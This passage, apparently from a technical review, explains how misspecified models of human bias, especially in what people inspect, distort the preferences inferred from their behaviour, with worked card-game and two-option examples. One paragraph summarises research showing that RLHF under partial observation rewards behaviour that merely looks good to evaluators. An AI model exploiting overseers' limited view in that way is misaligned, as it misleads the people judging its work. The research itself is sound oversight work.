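The averages weight the two kinds of choice by how often she makes them, 73% and 27%. After 20 choices, the observer who assumes that she knew both values typically reaches odds of about $10^8$ to 1 in favour of the wrong θ, while the observer who conditions on what she inspected reaches about 236 to 1 in favour of the right one. The second observer also counts each choice of A as slight evidence for θ = 3, but her occasional choices of B outweigh it, since someone with θ = 3 would hardly ever choose B without inspecting it.

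Her choices reveal that B was worth 4 to her when she chose. If θ could be any number, the first observer would infer θ = 4, mistaking her average for the value of a good B. The second observer knows that 4 is the average of 1 and θ, and so infers θ = 7.

Checking the fit won't expose the mistake, because an observer who can also adjust $\beta$ can match her 73% choice rate exactly with θ = 3 and $\beta = 0.5$. That model's predictions fail only when the circumstances change. If somebody tells her that B has turned out well, she will pick it with probability 0.88, but the model still predicts 0.27.

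The example doesn't depend on picking an unlucky quarter of the cases. When A is worth 7 and B has turned out well, the first observer still moves towards the wrong θ, by 0.49 per choice. When B has turned out badly, this observer learns nothing about θ. If the person had instead inspected B and found a 7, she would have compared it with the 6 she expects from A and picked B 73% of the time. The same observer, still falsely believing that she knew both values, would then have moved towards the true θ by 0.92 per choice. The knowledge assumption is false in both versions, but it misleads the observer only when the person inspects A instead of B.

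### Using the inspection as evidence

An observer who can see what the person inspected might try to learn from that too. Suppose the observer assumes that the person inspects near-optimally, following a Boltzmann rule over expected payoffs with a rationality parameter of 10.

If θ is 7, the payoffs are those in the first table, and she inspects A with probability 0.006. If θ is 3, inspecting B is pointless too, because she would choose A even if B turned out to be good. Choosing at once is worth 6, either inspection is worth 5.8, and she inspects A with probability 0.107. So seeing her inspect A favours θ = 3 over θ = 7 by about 17 to 1.

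The reasoning is sound if she searches well, because someone who would love a good B should inspect B. But a favourite-sampler inspects A whether θ is 3 or 7, so her inspecting A is no evidence about θ.

This assumption undoes the benefit of knowing what she saw. The observer who conditions on her evidence gains 0.27 per case from her choices but loses 2.8 from her inspections. If the observer treats each inspection as a separate piece of evidence, 20 cases lead to odds of about $10^{22}$ to 1 for the wrong θ, far worse than for the observer who never noticed that she was searching. With a rationality parameter of 1 for the inspections, the loss is only 0.18 per case, and the observer still favors the correct θ. The loss equals the gain when the parameter is about 1.4.

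Assuming a more rational choice, with a higher $\beta$, does similar harm. If the observer assumes that she knew both values, each choice of A shifts the log-odds by $2\beta$ towards the wrong θ, so trebling $\beta$ moves the observer towards the wrong θ three times as fast. A lower $\beta$ slows this shift but never reverses it. More data doesn't help either, because the choices favour the wrong θ on average. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a comparable reversal for pairwise ratings made with limited attention.

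### When a bias helps the observer

Chan and colleagues found that biased people are often no harder to learn from than rational ones, if the observer has the right model of the bias. They used simulated people because there is no independent way to check the reward function inferred for a real person.

Chan and colleagues ran their main test on 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. The reward function had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. With 30 steps and the correct model, every bias in their catalogue except a distorted view of gains and losses could, at some strength, make the person more informative than a perfectly rational one. Strong optimism was the most informative. The comparison used each bias at its most informative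 strength, so it shows what is possible, not what a typical bias does. At extreme strengths, many of the biases made inference worse.

Rational behaviour can be the same for many different goals. In one driving task, an observer had to infer which of four reward functions a simulated driver had from how it merged into traffic. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function, so their behaviour gave the observer only 0.004 nats of information, out of the about 1.39 nats needed to identify the reward function with certainty. Drivers that planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if their reward function put enough weight on speed, and their behaviour gave 0.70 nats.

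Favourite-sampling can make a person's behaviour either less or more informative about θ. It destroys information when the question is whether θ is 7 or 3. An optimal sampler would inspect B if θ were 7 and choose at once if it were 3, so seeing whether she inspects B would be enough to tell the two apart. Favourite-sampling adds information when the question is whether θ is 9 or 10 and the truth is 9. An optimal sampler inspects B under both values and, when B is good, takes it nearly every time. A favourite-sampler who has seen a 5 for A compares it with an average of 5 or 5.5 for B, which is close enough that small differences in θ affect her choice. Each of her choices gives an observer with the right model 0.031 in log-odds, compared with 0.017 for the optimal sampler.

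The same paper gives the most direct evidence of how the wrong model harms inference. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, the inferences were sometimes so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. One of their cases closely resembles the unexamined option B. A short-sighted person in a grid can only "see" a nearby reward and heads for it. The observer assumes she has weighed it against a distant one, and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

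A model of a person's bias can be useful without being exact. In many of the tests, an observer who had the type of bias right but its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. This suggests that a rough estimate of favourite-sampling from the card game could help, but that is an extrapolation, because none of the simulated people had to decide what to look at and most of the tests took place in tiny artificial worlds. Fixing $\beta$ at 10 also made the tests demanding for the Boltzmann model, and a lower value would probably have done less harm.

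### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the reward error can be large in some cases and stays small in others.

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real behaviour and the model, which is the average log-odds per action in favour of the true model over the assumed one. Their negative result holds for any task with continuous actions. Whatever the data and the assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, and for whom the inferred reward function is badly wrong.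 The proof deliberately constructs such a person. In their illustration, people with one rare kind of preference are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick an action from a tiny interval, and the one action in the data falls inside it. The interval is so narrow that these people's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, and that seems right.

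Their positive result says that if both the real and the assumed behaviour are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters $\theta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ is the value that the true model would have given, $D$ is the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into, and $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves. Roughly, the condition requires that an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises never regains it as the parameter rises further. Somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

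They also bound $D$ for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For a person with false beliefs about what her actions lead to, the bound is the size of the error in her beliefs times $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 400, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

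The experiments are more reassuring than the bounds. In three small grids, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model became closer to the simulated person's behavior. Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. They mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot in varying proportions to get human models of increasing accuracy. The more accurate models again produced more accurate inferred rewards.

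But the experiment improved the model smoothly, by mixing in more and more of the right answer. Real modellers fix one bias and leave another, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the remaining bias then does more damage than before. This happened in the two-option example, where the observer correctly modelled what the person had seen but overestimated how well she chose what to look at. Each task also had only one unknown number to infer. Finally, the stability theorem covers small model errors, so it is of little use in the two-option example, where the model that assumes full knowledge has a large divergence, about 1.0, at the true θ.

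### What formal results say about inverse reinforcement learning

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which wrong models of the human would still let an observer with unlimited data infer a good enough reward function.

If "good enough" means recommending the right actions, the Boltzmann model is good enough whenever the person gives every action some chance and the best action in each situation is her most likely one. Her mistakes may otherwise follow any pattern. This condition explains both versions of the two-option example. When A is worth 5 and B is worth 7, the favourite-sampler picks B 27% of the time, so the observer gets it wrong. The person who inspected B picks it 73% of the time, so the observer gets it right, even though neither person behaves like an informed Boltzmann chooser.

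If the inferred preferences must correctly rank every possible way of behaving, and not just identify the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong $\beta$ but no other error. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, even if the preferences only need to identify the best behavior. The field therefore has good reason to prefer Boltzmann noise to strict optimality.

These results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish a slight error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance that runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all behaviour identically, to 1, for those that rank it in opposite order. The paper concludes that for any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, an arbitrarily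 small change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1.

When a person is nearly indifferent between two options, a small change in her choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking. If she values A above B by 0.001, she chooses A with probability 0.50025 at $\beta = 1$. If that probability were 0.0005 lower, the observer would conclude that she prefers B. That ranking is backwards, although acting on it would lose her only 0.001 in value each time.

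A wrong discount factor can do more harm. Suppose a person gets a reward of 90 for entering a room and a reward of −100 for leaving it a day later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the −100 is worth −90 today and the two rewards cancel, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes them. With a factor of 0.91, entering gives her a net reward of −1, or −1 million if the amounts are a million times larger. An observer who assumes 0.9 when the true factor is 0.91 therefore can't exclude reward functions that are far from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that, for nearly all the usual models, no discount factor other than the true one, however close, guarantees an error below 0.5. The same is true of a mistake about what follows from the person's actions.

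Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined, that real data seldom single out one reward function, and that two sets of parameters can be close together but represent opposite preferences. The last objection is fair, as the 0.001 case shows. But the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues bound the average error under conditions that exclude the bad cases, and Skalse and Abate show that the bad cases exist when the observer allows every reward function. Restricting the candidate reward functions can remove these cases, as both of Skalse and Abate's papers acknowledge, provided that the true reward function is still among the candidates. This seems realistic in a shop, where an observer may only want to know how much a customer cares about three or four features. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse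 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment of the same questions, adds that the Boltzmann model leaves little ambiguity as long as people use the inferred reward function in the setting it came from.

Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person was choosing among. In some cases, these observers made catastrophic errors. An observer would make a similar mistake by assuming that a shopper had considered every laptop when the shopper never noticed half of them.

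### Observers who know what the person believes

In the two-option example, the fix was to work out what the person believed and reason from that. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a person compares pieces of a machine's behaviour after seeing only part of what happened. A learner that ignores her limited view, even with unlimited comparisons, favours the behaviour she would *believe* to be best from what she can observe. The reward it learns therefore omits anything bad that her observations leave out.

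Knowing her beliefs is necessary for the repair but may not be sufficient. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out when it is sufficient. The paper calls a belief model complete if any change to the reward function that leaves the person's feedback the same also leaves the true payoffs the same. In the two-option example, the observer knew that a bad B is worth 1, so an average of 4 implied θ = 7. If the observer also had to infer the value of a bad B, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5 would all fit, and choices made without inspecting B could never distinguish them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* also includes a case in which no human model leads to a good outcome.

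Another approach is to ask questions that allow preferences to be inferred without knowing the person's beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare short stretches of behaviour by adding the reward they can see to their own estimate of what will follow. The paper proves that an observer can recover the reward function from such comparisons whatever the person believes about the future. The proof assumes that her reward is determined by what she observes, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. The method would not help with someone who has never looked at option B.

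Observers can also misjudge what a person still remembers. If a shopper read the reviews of B a week ago and has forgotten them, it is a mistake to infer her preferences as if she remembered everything she ever looked at. Earlier work on inferring preferences mostly left out memory limits, but *More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes a general model of people who have them.

### Evidence from insurance and shopping data

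All the errors described so far come from simulations, proofs or tasks with a known goal. Economists have looked for the same distortion in real purchases, using models of *limited consideration*. In these models, a buyer chooses the best of the options she considered, and the observer has to infer which options she considered.

*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) applies such a model to households choosing insurance. Some households weigh risks by their actual probabilities, as expected-utility theory requires, and others overweight them. The estimated share of expected-utility households was 20% when the model assumed that every household considered every available bundle of policies, 30% in an intermediate model, and almost half when households could overlook bundles. So the first model would have classified more than half of the last model's expected-utility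 households as overweighting risks.

Nobody knows the true share, so the study can't prove that "almost half" is right. It does show how much the preferences we infer can depend on what we assume people looked at. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) offers some support for treating preferences and search as distinct. It reports an experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options. The data were consistent with preferences staying the same while consideration changed. The standard model, which assumes that people consider every option, fails to identify preferences in this setting.

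Even with a model of search, the inferred preferences can be distorted, because the model may be wrong. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) assumes that shoppers are unaware of some products until they find them. An analyst might instead assume that shoppers search at random, or that they know some features of every product before they start. Given the same data on what people considered and bought, these models lead to different conclusions about how much a short search reflects people's tastes and how much it reflects the effort of searching. If a customer looked at two laptops, one analyst concludes that she finds searching tedious and another that the rest didn't appeal to her.

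### When a simple Boltzmann model is good enough

The Boltzmann rule still has real advantages. It has one parameter, it applies to nearly any kind of choice, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem it recovers the right recommendations from people with many kinds of biases. If the aim is only to predict or imitate what people do under the same conditions, the inferred reward function doesn't have to be true. In the two-option example, θ = 3 with $\beta = 0.5$ predicts the person's choices well until someone changes what the person can see.

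Much of the harm in published comparisons also comes from assuming too much rationality, which is easy to avoid. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated the rationality level $\beta$ by first asking people to pursue a goal that the observer already knew. In simulated grids, the estimate worked better than the common default of $\beta = 1$ for short-sighted people and for people who care only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, and an observer with the true model of the bias often did much better still. In a small study with seven people, the estimated $\beta$ improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control was slippery. It made little difference to inference from comparisons, where people were already nearly optimal.

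Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating $\beta$, the person's assumed rationality, rather than overestimating it. If a person makes a mistake that lowers her reward by $d$, the model gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta d}$ under her true reward function, so that function becomes exponentially less credible as $\beta$ grows. If she makes no mistakes, her true reward function fits as well as any other at every $\beta$, and a low value only slows the observer's inference.

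Their method reduces the error in the two-option example but doesn't remove it. Suppose the observer first watches the favourite-sampler with θ known to be 7, in equal numbers of all four combinations of A and B, and assumes that she knows both values. The best-fitting $\beta$ is then 0.26. If the observer then infers θ from cases where A is worth 5 and B has turned out well, 20 choices lead to odds of about 125 to 1 for the wrong value. That is much better than $10^8$ to 1, because the observer can still revise that conclusion. If the calibration had used only the cases where she misses a better B, the best-fitting $\beta$ would have been 0 and the observer would have learned nothing from her choices, which would still have been better than becoming confident in the wrong value.

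The theoretical justifications for the rule have the same gap. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) spells out a derivation of the rule from limited effort to investigate the options, but it requires the person to start out indifferent between them, which someone with a favourite does not. The satisficing derivation by Jeon and colleagues doesn't cover the favourite-sampler either. When A is 5 and B is 7, a person with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random and averages 6, and a higher $\beta$ raises that average. The favourite-sampler averages 5.5 in those cases, before any deduction for the inspection, so no $\beta$ of zero or more describes her.

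*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative that allows for systematic mistakes, suggests testing the Boltzmann rule on people whose reward function is known. If the rule can't explain what they do, it can't recover the right reward function when it is unknown. This is too strong as a strict claim, since by Skalse and Abate's theorem a model can fit badly and still recommend the right actions. The test should also include cases where the best option is one that people tend not to look at. If those cases are rare in practice, or if the observer can make sure that people have seen the relevant facts before they choose, a Boltzmann model with a modest $\beta$ is probably good enough. If people often pass over a better option because they never looked at it, the observer needs a model of where they look.

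## Inferring preferences and sampling biases together

The obvious way for an observer to learn a model of where people look is from their behaviour, but the observer is already using that behaviour to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't determine both from behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees.

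### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her biases and all her rationality. Her policy, $\pi = p(R)$, is her behaviour in every possible situation. The observer knows $\pi$ completely and has to infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

Any reward function $R$ can fit a person's behavior perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the person's policy $\pi$. The more familiar ambiguity in IRL shrinks when the observer watches an optimal person in more environments, but this one doesn't necessarily shrink, because an unrestricted planner can do anything in each new environment.

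The paper constructs several pairs that fit any policy. They look absurd when we apply them to somebody playing the card game:

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean for a card player |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Returns her actual behaviour, whatever the rewards | She wants nothing and turns over cards out of pure habit |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
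| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most |
| Her real reward function with its sign reversed | Her real planner, which now reverses the sign of its input | She wants to lose her bets and keeps winning them by mistake |

An observer who can't narrow down the reward function can't safely act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

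### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy itself. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the first three pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. The sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the real one because it differs only by two minus signs.

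They also conjecture that the real pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would pick a wrong answer. One of their reasons is that the real pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In a well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, so any particular split of behaviour into wants and mistakes adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

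The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If a card player followed the seven-parameter model from earlier, the shortest description of her behaviour might be that model plus her goal. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the same description and a little more. Under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 extra bits would favour the real pair by about a million to one. But when the pairs differ by only a few bits, the programming language determines which is shorter, and the choice of language has nothing to do with the player. This is most obvious for the sign-reversed pair, which is almost the same length as the real one.

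Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to repair the simplicity prior. Penalizing long running times doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its input runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be comparably complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but would still allow a hybrid that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

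People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An observer needs such assumptions too, and the neural planner of Shah and colleagues already relied on some, such as that a person plans similarly in similar environments.

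### What breaks the tie

The easiest assumption to defend is that a player who has read the rules is trying to win. The observer can then take the reward function from the card game's points and attribute whatever it doesn't explain in the player's behaviour to the planner. If the assumption is slightly wrong, the inference shouldn't change much. Players who find the cards tedious, for example, have a reward function that differs a little from the official one, but they still want to win.

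Mirrored goals help separate favourite-sampling from a general pull towards high cards. Suppose a player's log-odds of looking in the row with the higher card are $h + b$ when she wants the bigger row and $h - b$ when she wants the smaller one. Here $h$ is any pull towards high cards that doesn't depend on the goal, including a sensible interest in the more informative row, and $b$ is favourite-sampling. If she looks there 70% of the time under the BIG goal, the log-odds are 0.85, and any $h$ and $b$ that add up to 0.85 fit. If she also looks there 50% of the time under the SMALL goal, the log-odds are 0, so $h$ and $b$ must both be 0.42. The method assumes that $h$ is the same under both goals. It is also hard to use outside the laboratory, because a shop can't reverse what its customers want. A researcher could ask volunteers to find the lightest laptop and then the heaviest, but they might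 not search the way they would for themselves.

Third, assuming a structure for the bias helps the observer. Hunt and colleagues' model uses a single number, β6, to relate favourite-sampling to the gap between the visible cards. The observer can then use looks at a 7 and a 3 to predict looks at a 9 and a 2, instead of estimating a separate bias for each of the 90 pairs of unequal cards. But errors in the assumed structure also carry over from one pair to another. We saw that a β6 that fits widely separated cards predicts too little bias for close ones, so an observer using it would treat looks at close pairs as weaker evidence about the goal than they are.

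Finally, the observer can record what people looked at as well as what they chose. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows why this might help. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite reward functions.

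Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside Alice's algorithm to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer can tell what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled program. A record of whether she studied the cards or Bob's face would be a rough substitute, but not proof, because people who want money also read faces. What she looks at is also behaviour, so without further assumptions the theorem applies to it too, and some absurd planner will explain both what she looked at and her call.

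### Carrying a bias from one task to another

None of this shows how Alice shops for laptops. Observing the planner with known goals reveals only what it does with those goals, and in principle it could do something quite different with any other. An observer who measures favourite-sampling in the card game and uses the result elsewhere is assuming that the habit carries over to other tasks, and the evidence on that is discouraging. For example, the model that researchers extracted from a neural network for the dot-uncovering task had no term for favouring the redder patch.

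An observer who is wrong about how someone samples information can become confident of the wrong preference. Suppose the observer assumes that a person looks at the option she favours 60% of the time, but in the new task she looks at both options equally often. Her looks then contain no information about what she wants, but each one shifts the observer's odds by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other. After 25 looks, about one observer in five will have odds of more than 7 to 1 for the wrong preference. If she instead looks more often at the option she doesn't favour, more looks will make the observer increasingly confident of the wrong preference.

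It is therefore better to use the card game to set a prior for the bias than to fix its value. The prior should be wide enough to include no bias and some bias in the opposite direction. Behaviour in the new task can then narrow the estimate, especially if the observer can set the goal in a few trials. For example, the observer could ask volunteers to find the laptop with the longest battery life and record which pages they open.

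### The joint inference, step by step

Let $r$ be a candidate reward function and $b$ a candidate setting of the bias parameters. The person makes inspections $s_1, \dots, s_T$, finds $o_1, \dots, o_T$, and then stops and chooses $c$. Her beliefs after step $t$ are $\mu_t$. The observer computes

$$P(r, b \mid s, o, c) \;\propto\; P(r)\,P(b)\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid \mu_{t-1}, r, b)\;\; P(\text{stop},\, c \mid \mu_T, r, b)$$

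as follows:

1. Give each candidate reward function a prior probability, $P(r)$.
2. Give each candidate bias a prior probability, $P(b)$, for instance from the spread of biases among card players. The formula treats wants and biases as independent to begin with.
3. For each inspection, calculate how likely somebody with these wants, this bias and her beliefs at that moment would have been to look there instead of looking elsewhere or stopping.
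4. Update her beliefs with what she found. The probability of the finding itself depends on the world and not on what she wants, so it cancels out. If the observer can't see what she found, the calculation has to average over the possibilities.
5. Calculate how likely she would have been to stop at that point and make the choice she made, given her final beliefs.
6. Multiply everything together for each combination of $r$ and $b$, and rescale so that the results add up to one. To find out what she wants, add up the probabilities of each $r$ over all values of $b$.

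The addition at the end keeps the observer from committing to one best guess about the bias. In step 4, the observer also assumes that she updates correctly. If she may not, the parameters in $b$ must also cover biased updating.

### What one look at a 7 reveals

Suppose somebody is playing one of the ADD conditions, with a 7 showing in row A and a 3 in row B. The observer doesn't know whether her goal is the biggest sum or the smallest and gives each a probability of 0.50. She decides to turn over a third card. In the example used to explain β6, a player looks in the 7's row with probability 0.60 if the goal is biggest and 0.40 if it is smallest. If she looks there, the probability that her goal is biggest becomes

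$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.60}{0.50 \times 0.60 + 0.50 \times 0.40} = 0.60$$

If the same thing happens in three separate deals with the same goal, and the looks are independent given the goal and the bias, the probability becomes $0.60^3/(0.60^3 + 0.40^3)$, or 0.77.

An observer who assumes optimal sampling learns nothing about the player's goal from these looks. In ADD, an optimal sampler who has to turn over another card is indifferent between the rows under both goals, so each look is equally likely under either goal and the observer stays at 0.50. In MULTIPLY, the optimal sampler prefers one row, but it is the same row whether she wants the bigger product or the smaller one. In the mirrored conditions, the player's search reveals something about her goal only because she is biased.

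A player's decision to keep looking is also evidence about her goal. With the values used earlier to illustrate β4 and β5, a player who has seen a 9 on an AA trial buys another card with probability 0.09 if the goal is biggest and 0.12 if it is smallest. Buying one therefore shifts the odds towards smallest by a factor of about 4/3.

So far the observer has known the size of the bias. If the observer instead thinks β6 is equally likely to be 0 or 0.05, three looks at the 7's row raise the probability of "biggest" to only 0.64. If β6 is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05, the looks don't raise that probability at all. As with the earlier sign-reversed pair, a player who wants the smallest sum and avoids looking at her favourite would look in the same places as one who wants the biggest sum and tends to look at hers.

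Her bets can break this tie. Suppose the third card is a 5 each time, which brings row A to 12. Row B can then beat it only if its hidden card is a 10, so leaving out ties, row A has the bigger sum with probability 8/9. If we take the value of a bet to be its chance of winning and set $\beta$ to 3, she bets on the row she thinks will win 91% of the time. She bets on row A in all three deals:

| Goal | Habit | Chance of three looks at the 7's row | Chance of three bets on it | Posterior from looks only | Posterior from looks and bets |
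|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest | Looks at her favourite | 0.216 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Biggest | Avoids her favourite | 0.064 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Smallest | Looks at her favourite | 0.064 | 0.0007 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| Smallest | Avoids her favourite | 0.216 | 0.0007 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |

The bets make it almost certain that she wants the biggest sum. Given that goal, her three looks are evidence about her habit, and they raise the probability that she looks at her favourite from 0.50 to 0.77. An observer who knew her habit but not her goal would have used the same looks to infer her goal, also with a probability of 0.77.

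Each bet changes the odds by a factor of about 10 and each look by a factor of only 1.5, so an observer who can see clear-cut bets gains little from the looks. The looks matter more when the player hasn't bet yet or when her bets are close calls. The bets help only because the observer assumes that she bets to win. If the observer thought beforehand that she was equally likely to bet on the row she expects to lose, the probability of "biggest" would return to 0.50.

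### Learning when to ignore the search

Joint inference also corrects most of the error in the earlier two-option example. The observer there had to decide whether option B was worth 7 or 3 to a person who always inspected her favourite, option A. The observer assumed that she searched well, and so took each inspection as evidence for the wrong value, 3, at odds of about 17 to 1.

Now suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.1 to her always inspecting her favourite and 0.9 to her searching near-optimally. Her first inspection of A favours the wrong value by about 1.9 to 1. After her second, the two inspections together favour it by only 1.1 to 1, and after her third, they barely favour it at all. Someone who searched well would hardly ever inspect A so often, whatever B was worth to her, so the observer concludes that she is a favourite-sampler and stops treating her inspections as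 evidence about B. Her choices are still evidence, and over 20 cases they favour the right value by about 236 to 1, as before.

The observer loses little by allowing for this bias if she does search well. Under the near-optimal model, she inspects B with probability 0.95 if a good B is worth 7 and 0.11 if it is worth 3. A favourite-sampler never inspects B, so one inspection of B rules out that habit and favours 7 by about 9 to 1, as it would for an observer who had never considered the bias. The example is easy because the true habit is one of only two candidates. If she had some other habit, such as inspecting whichever option she saw advertised last, the observer would have to explain her behaviour with those two candidates and could still misjudge her preferences.

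### Beliefs, temptations and human judges

Evans and colleagues carried out a joint inference of this kind for the simulated diner who took a long route to a vegetarian café. They inferred how much she likes each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how noisy her choices are. They gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and calculated the posterior probability of every combination.

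In the posterior, the diner's inferred preferences depend on her beliefs, which a single best guess would hide. If she strongly believes that the noodle shop is open when it is closed, her route is best explained by a love of noodles. If she doesn't believe that it is open, her route provides no evidence about how much she likes them. An observer who doesn't know what she believes should therefore keep both possibilities.

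In one test, a diner ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. This was because on the second occasion she went out of her way to avoid passing a doughnut shop, as someone who expected to give in to temptation would. The same model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The probability that she preferred the café rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy choices less likely in the prior.

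They showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% said that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because 54% is compatible with an even split and a share of people isn't the same as a probability. If every judge had been 59% sure of the café and had named the more likely option, all 50 would have named the café. The result does show that many people don't infer preferences simply from how often somebody chooses each option.

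A more informative experiment asked people to explain in their own words why a diner took a particular route. They mostly mentioned a false belief, a preference for one shop over another, or a temptation, and few gave explanations that the model couldn't express. The model and the people agreed on the three most likely explanations for both routes tested (31 people explained one route and 40 the other). Temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences. The model ranked it lower because temptation can explain why a diner heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut only if she likes the café more, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut. Explanations that work only for a narrow range of values automatically get less weight. A favourite-sampling explanation that needed a very particular β6 would get less weight for the same reason.

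A model can agree with human judges and still be wrong about the diner. If Armstrong and Mindermann are correct, the judges agree because they share normative assumptions, and matching their judgements means adopting those assumptions without testing them. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Their diner also has no bias in how she gathers information. They wrote each kind of diner as a short computer program, so adding a version that checks up on her favourite restaurant first would be fairly easy.

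### Trading accuracy against speed and cost

Doctors decide which tests to order and when to stop testing, and those decisions reveal what they care about. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, infer these priorities from records of tests and diagnoses. In their model, a decision-maker orders tests one at a time and has to settle on a diagnosis before a deadline, such as a complication of the disease, which may come at any moment. Some tests bring the deadline closer. The decision-maker wants to keep the following loss small:

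$$\ell = \eta_a(h)\,[\text{wrong diagnosis}] + \eta_b(h)\,[\text{too late}] + \sum_t \eta_c(\lambda_t)\,c(\lambda_t)$$

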